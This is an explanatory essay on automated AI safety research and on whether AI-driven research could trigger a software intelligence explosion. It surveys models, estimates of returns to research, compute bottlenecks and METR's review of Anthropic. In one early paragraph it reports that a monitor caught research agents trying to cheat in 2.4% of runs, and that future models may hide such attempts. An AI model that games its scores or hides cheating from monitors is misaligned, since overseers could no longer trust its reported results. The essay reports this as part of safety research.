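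In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the broader task of correcting ten known faults in small models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent searched the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each fault, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model. These methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the comparison favours the AI. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

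In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the safety of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is the most relevant result for Leike's plan, which depends on each generation of AI aligning a more capable one. However, the score covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. A monitoring system also caught attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the agents' runs, and Anthropic warns that future models may hide such attempts better.

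Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Before releasing a more capable system, someone must decide whether all the test results together show that it is safe. Nobody can safely check that decision by releasing the system and waiting, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Human judgement is also unreliable on this kind of question, so Leike's point that judging work is easier than producing it is little reassurance here. Training AI to win human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

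Errors can also overlap. Suppose each of three tests misses one dangerous system in ten. If the tests fail independently, one dangerous system in a thousand will pass all three. But if copies of the same model designed the tests, and the tests share a blind spot, as many as one in ten could pass all three. Anyone who assumed independence would then underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous system by a factor of 100.

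Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode" and that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. He hopes to compensate by having AI try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. Repetition removes chance errors but not errors that every copy of the AI makes. AI will probably speed up much of safety research, but people may still lack a reliable way to tell when the work is finished. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have been better aligned, but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

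### The case against slowing down

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen became one of the best known in 2023. They argue that people feared many technologies that later made life better, and that the harm done by restrictions is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a medicine would have saved had it arrived sooner. Amodei does not share their opposition to limits, but he also says that regulation or misplaced fear reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Belrose argues that governments do not pause most new technologies, so people who want to pause AI must show that a pause would do clearly more good than harm.

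The comparison with past technologies is fair for most uses of AI. If a diagnostic tool makes mistakes, people can notice them and improve it. The comparison is much less convincing for systems that could take control, because people can correct a mistake only while they are still in charge. The historical record is also biased, since no one would be left to record a technology that had ended civilisation. Earlier inventions also played a smaller part in creating their successors. As Chan and colleagues point out, better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but AI could take over a growing share of the design work until no engineers were needed.

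Accelerationists also fear that restrictions would concentrate power. Belrose thinks a worldwide pause would need a global authority so strong that it could lead to permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* that a pause might never end. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but other moratoria have turned into indefinite bans. The danger of concentrated power is real, particularly if inspectors are allowed to disable data centres in other countries. But unrestricted development can concentrate power too, as Chan and colleagues warn. The effect of restrictions depends largely on how governments write them, since a limit on all the leading companies would give others time to catch up.

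Belrose's most specific objection is that lifting a pause all at once could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, if a pause stopped work on AI software but not on chips, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capabilities. In 2023 Belrose expected a slow takeoff as long as nobody interfered, because each improvement in AI required much more computing power than the last.

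Automated research makes that expectation less reliable, because it could produce a jump even without a pause. Anyone who agrees with Belrose that jumps are dangerous would have a reason to limit how fast such research moves. Some people who hope for great benefits from AI already want the means to do so. Amodei and others signed a 2026 statement, reproduced by Clark, that asked the US government for such tools and also said that AI could help create a dramatically better future.

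## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Automated research could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities because each improvement would also make the AI systems doing the research more productive. Progress accelerates if their productivity rises faster than the work gets harder, and slows if it rises more slowly. Most models of this process assume a fixed stock of chips. If progress still sped up enough to fit years of advances into months, better software alone would have produced what is called a software intelligence explosion.

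Solomonoff devised the simplest model of such a feedback loop, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over all the research behind the doubling. After two years the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total time in years is

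S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, 2, so the sum S satisfies S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years. Solomonoff recognised that this only shows that such a model must break down before then.

The toy model also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much research as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only just make up for it, and every doubling would take two years.

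In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a fixed stock of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Eth and Davidson then vary how many papers each later doubling of efficiency takes, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

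| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if difficulty triples | Months | Papers needed if difficulty rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress fades if the number of papers needed triples each time and accelerates if it rises by only half. In the second case, progress in the model reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is a doubling of the work. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore rules out an explosion only if they are getting harder fast enough.

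### The standard equation

Economists use a more general version of this model to study innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can, for example, run twice as many AI systems of the same ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment.
- E is the amount of effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
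- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

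growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling the research labour multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ, while doubling software quality divides that rate by 2^β. When people do the research, better software does not add researchers, so the growth rate falls unless companies keep hiring.

Full automation links the two quantities. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

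growth rate = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

The step E = kA is less secure when software becomes more intelligent than when it just needs less compute to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A in that case, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord points out that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability. He thinks the model may still serve as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

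### How fast the equation runs

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of improvement from software alone. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Adding up nine doublings gives

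4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year. The equation breaks down within about 19 months, because that is the sum of the same series continued forever.

This example depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who made the estimates, call exponents above 1 unrealistic in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They hope the data can still be used to estimate the ratio r, even though λ and β cannot be estimated separately. The time to reach a tenfold pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β, as the table shows. Every row starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

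| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |
| 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 135% | never |

r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.60, the software would have to become about a million times better before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach its limits first.

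The calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, because the arrival of millions of automated researchers would probably speed up progress at once. If the first doubling took half as long, the times in the table would also halve.

Progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the combined yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending when they wrote. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

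### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated. When software improves at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must be growing at the same rate, because otherwise the growth rate of the software would change. This means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research labour

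Eth and Davidson apply this to computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They urge particular caution about this figure because most programmers do not work on improving algorithms.

The same arithmetic weakens Thorstad's argument from the chip industry. He cites an eighteenfold rise, from the early 1970s to the 2010s, in the number of researchers needed to double chip density. That is a little over four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of density, an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report estimates of r between 5 and 7 for computing hardware, though these count spending on equipment as well as labour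 and may be too high. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, yet r stayed far above 1. Better chips did not create more chip engineers, so this high r did not lead to runaway progress.

For AI software the numbers are lower. The best data Eth and Davidson found are for computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjusted for gains in ability and for improvements made after a model's main training, and got a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which a software intelligence explosion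 would not have.

Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with how fast software became more efficient. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, but the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1.

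These intervals do not capture all the uncertainty, because the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, but the count for language models leaves out the researchers who developed it. Counting every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have increased it.

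Some of the likely errors make r look too high. Software and computing power improved together, so researchers may have credited their algorithms with gains that came from more chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more at large scale than at small scale. Such discoveries might be rarer if the stock of chips were fixed.

Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates measure only how efficiently developers carry out the first and longest stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that let a model act as an agent. Ho and Whitfill think that including university researchers might also raise the estimate, because their numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than companies' have. A gain in researchers' ability may also be worth more than the same proportional gain in their numbers.

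Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort directly, without counting papers, from the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew faster than staff, and they gave it about two thirds of the weight. By this measure, research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

All these figures assume that extra AI researchers can replace extra chips. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits research as much as Ho and Whitfill's weights imply, r falls by two thirds and all the central estimates drop below 1. This is the most serious doubt about the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and the evidence does not settle it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) got opposite answers from two reasonable models.

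The equation may also fail during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply both many times over within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. It therefore implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even if every experiment took longer than that. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics of this kind will not help much. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software.

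The historical evidence therefore makes acceleration plausible but does not show that it is likely. It also undermines the common argument that diminishing returns alone would prevent an explosion, because research in several fields has shown both diminishing returns and an r above 1 at the same time.

### How large the burst could be

Even if r is above 1 today, it would eventually fall below 1, because improvements must become harder to find as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can support. At that limit, r falls to zero. The size of an explosion depends on how far software is from the limit.

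Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin at the moment when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips fixed and assume that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. They then run the model many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

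| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort at the start (already reduced to allow for fixed compute) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. A year of progress means the combined effect of a year of better software and more computing power at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so making three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and another three before OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

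The middle value for r depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also produces more capable researchers, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then reduce it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger computers. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people and weaker AI systems will already have made by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but small changes to a few of them would move the result below 1.

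The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They expect that AI could then surpass human efficiency, because people learn from little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things and cannot share what they know directly. They estimate this further gain at between 10,000-fold and ten-billion-fold, but admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

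The headline results also depend less on acceleration than they may seem to. Suppose progress got its immediate speed-up and then stayed at that pace, with no limits. A sixfold speed-up would be enough for three years of progress within a year, and the assumed range alone gives this a probability of about 60%. The table compares the simulation with this simpler case.

| Progress achieved | Simulation | Constant pace after the immediate speed-up |
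|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | about 60% | about 60% |
| At least 10 years within one year | about 20% | about 20% |
| At least 3 years within four months | about 40% | about 20% |
| At least 10 years within four months | about 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. Acceleration mainly affects the most sudden outcomes, which would leave governments the least time to respond. The first two rows depend mainly on the estimate of the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden based this partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When the researchers estimated the separate sources of speed-up, their answers implied 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden set their middle value lower to be cautious, and they say they don't have much confidence in the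 specific numbers.

### The time between generations

Before an improvement can make AI researchers more productive, a company has to develop it, train a new system, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time one round of this loop takes the generation time. The standard equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a similar delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps.

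A vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity, is much harder to reach when improvement comes in steps. Suppose each generation takes three months and squares the capability of the one before. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 by the end of the first year. By the end of the second year it is a 78-digit number. This is far faster than exponential growth, and the continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity on a finite date. With steps, though, capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of steps have taken place.

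Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Solomonoff's example meets the first condition, because its generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 1/2 year and so on add up to four years. But generation times can shrink towards zero and still not meet it. If they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then take forever, however much each one improved on the last. If generation times do shrink fast enough, the improvements can be modest and even get smaller each time, as long as their total has no limit.

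Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Ord notes that some loops are quick, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, which can take seconds. But these loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, so repeating them soon stops helping. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The default expectation is therefore very fast growth without a vertical asymptote. The standard equation cannot represent this, because in it any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

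Training time is the most important delay in a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say a frontier training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a new model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute. It could also improve existing models through shorter additional training, or build better tools around them. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which training had to get faster whenever research did, and the results hardly changed. But they assumed that training could keep getting shorter, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

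*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It uses a reproduction number, which is how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. The threshold is 1, as it is for the nuclear chain reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison. Above it, the effects multiply from one development cycle to the next. With a reproduction number of 2, the effect can at most double each cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds. To go faster, the company must shorten the cycle or raise the number.

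Burtsev's model also includes improvements that pass between companies. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its competitor. Neither company would sustain the process alone, but the two together would, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total. Measuring r inside one company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

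Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI took over their work and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, it would level off as the software approached its limits. Ord stresses that the lack of an asymptote would not make this safe. Even if automation only made research ten times faster, AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human-led research.

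It would also be hard to tell in advance which path progress was on. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach infinity, though the early figures might suggest that it would. Other measures can reach infinity without much change in what AI can do. If a system stopped making mistakes on a set of routine tasks, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, but it might still be unable to do anything harder. Burtsev adds that fast progress does not prove that AI is driving it, because more money and chips can have the same effect, and that self-reinforcing progress may at first look ordinary.

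Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for their main training runs. A company can measure these much more easily than r, and a steady fall would be an early warning. The warning would be imprecise, because near the threshold a tiny difference in r separates progress that fades from progress that accelerates, and current measurements are far too rough to detect that difference.

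## What could slow self-improvement, and how much speed-up has been measured

An AI company that uses AI to do its research can gain millions of automated researchers without gaining any chips, and those researchers still need compute to test their ideas by training models. They may also run short of data, or have to wait for people to do the parts of research that AI does badly. Any one of these constraints could stop progress from accelerating, even if there are plenty of improvements left to find.

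### When more researchers stop helping

Two inputs are complements if adding more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a month, which yield ten useful results. It then adds AI researchers but no compute.

| Researchers | Results if labour and compute are perfect complements | Results in an intermediate case | Results if they are perfect substitutes |
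|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 505 |

If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, every result needs its own experiment, so adding researchers alone produces no more results. Careful thought can replace an experiment entirely if the two are perfect substitutes. In the intermediate case, a hundred times as many researchers get ten times as many results from the same number of experiments.

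Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which ranges from 0 for perfect complements to infinity for perfect substitutes. Adding researchers can raise output without limit if the elasticity is 1 or above, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1. If labour and compute start out equally important, the ceiling is twice the original output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 times at 0.8. At 0.8, doubling output takes about five times as many researchers, tripling it takes 14 times as many, and a tenfold increase takes more than 4,000 times as many. A company could therefore speed up a good deal before a shortage of compute held it back.

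### Evidence from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can replace labour, companies should respond by buying much more compute per employee, but if the two have to be used together, that ratio should hardly change.

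The first model measures compute in raw calculations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a large number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

The second model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one and so may need testing near full scale. Models grew faster than computation became cheaper, so the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives an elasticity of about −0.1. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

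The models disagree because companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, and what that means depends on what happened to the price. If compute got cheaper, companies were probably choosing it over something else, but if it got more expensive, they probably could not do without it. The price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, so the right interpretation depends on whether researchers need calculations or experiments.

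Using smaller experiments does not change the result of the second model as long as they stay at the same fraction of full size. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the tests still grow along with the largest models. The shortage would ease only if researchers kept getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. They might manage that, but we can't tell from Whitfill and Wu's data, which end in 2024.

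Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model rests on better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first model were correct. They think an explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could cause one. They find this fairly implausible.

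### Data, judgement and the threshold for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other inputs that could run short, including high-quality data and human labour. Some economists expect a lack of data to hold models back, while others find that most improvements in AI software let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. Human labour could run short if AI can do most of a research project but lacks the taste to choose a good question. Companies would then get less and less from each additional AI system, because the same few people would still have to choose the questions. In the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and others, the agents that abandoned their most ambitious ideas within a day had this weakness.

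Progress could also accelerate in some abilities and not in others. AI systems might become very good at making software run faster without getting better at most economically valuable work or at the other improvements that AI research needs. Some shortages could ease over time, though, because a more productive economy can pay for more chips and data collection. Davidson and other economists worked out a general theory of such linked feedback loops earlier in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it.

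They then ask how strong the feedback must be to make an acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. This is the same condition as r above 1, except that AI's contribution to research can change over time. It may shrink as compute, data or human judgement runs short, so an acceleration can start and later stop.

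Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. They estimate that an acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, and a 9% gain to an increase of about 2.4 times. They describe this as a rough calculation and note that the 9% figure has been rising. Their estimate therefore suggests that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration when they wrote in September 2026, but not that it was far from doing so.

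### Inside Anthropic

Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the closest outside look at a company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

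METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
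| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

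METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

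Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed this evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help settle the dispute about compute. METR also says that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

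Even so, the assessment revealed more than the company had. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

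The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had passed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic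 acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Much more code, somewhat faster research

According to an October 2026 report by Infobae on Anthropic's securities filing, AI wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But AI led only about a quarter of the research, and people still closely directed most of it.

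Writing code is only one part of research, so the other parts limit how much research gains from faster coding, as in Narayanan's example of software engineering. When code is easier to write, people also build tools and test weak ideas that would not have been worth the effort before, so the amount of code rises faster than the number of good ideas.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress in proportion either. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to show how large the difference could be. Better software and more training compute both make models more capable. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, or 2.5 times as fast if software used to contribute two thirds. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally, with an elasticity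 of 1, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra therefore estimates that researchers had to become about four to nine times as productive.

She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. By this estimate, each researcher does ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, criticized a staff survey for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's calculation also assumes an elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not establish. If labour and compute are stronger complements than she assumes,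 researchers must have become even more productive to double the pace of progress.

### Other explanations for the change of pace

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The leading score on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of that year, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

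This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The industry as a whole sped up in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so its later pace stands out less. The explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration. METR still attributes most of the present pace to AI, for reasons that Anthropic removed from the report. Someone who hasn't seen those reasons has good grounds to believe that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker grounds to believe that AI is the main cause.

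Others have questioned the shape of the graph. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redraws it in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that the scores also fit a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, though a jump alone would not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise says that one jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. He adds that the report surprised some well-informed people, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

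If METR is right about the cause, its finding is relevant to the dispute about compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the view, which some economists had held, that compute was already limiting research so much that extra labour could hardly help.

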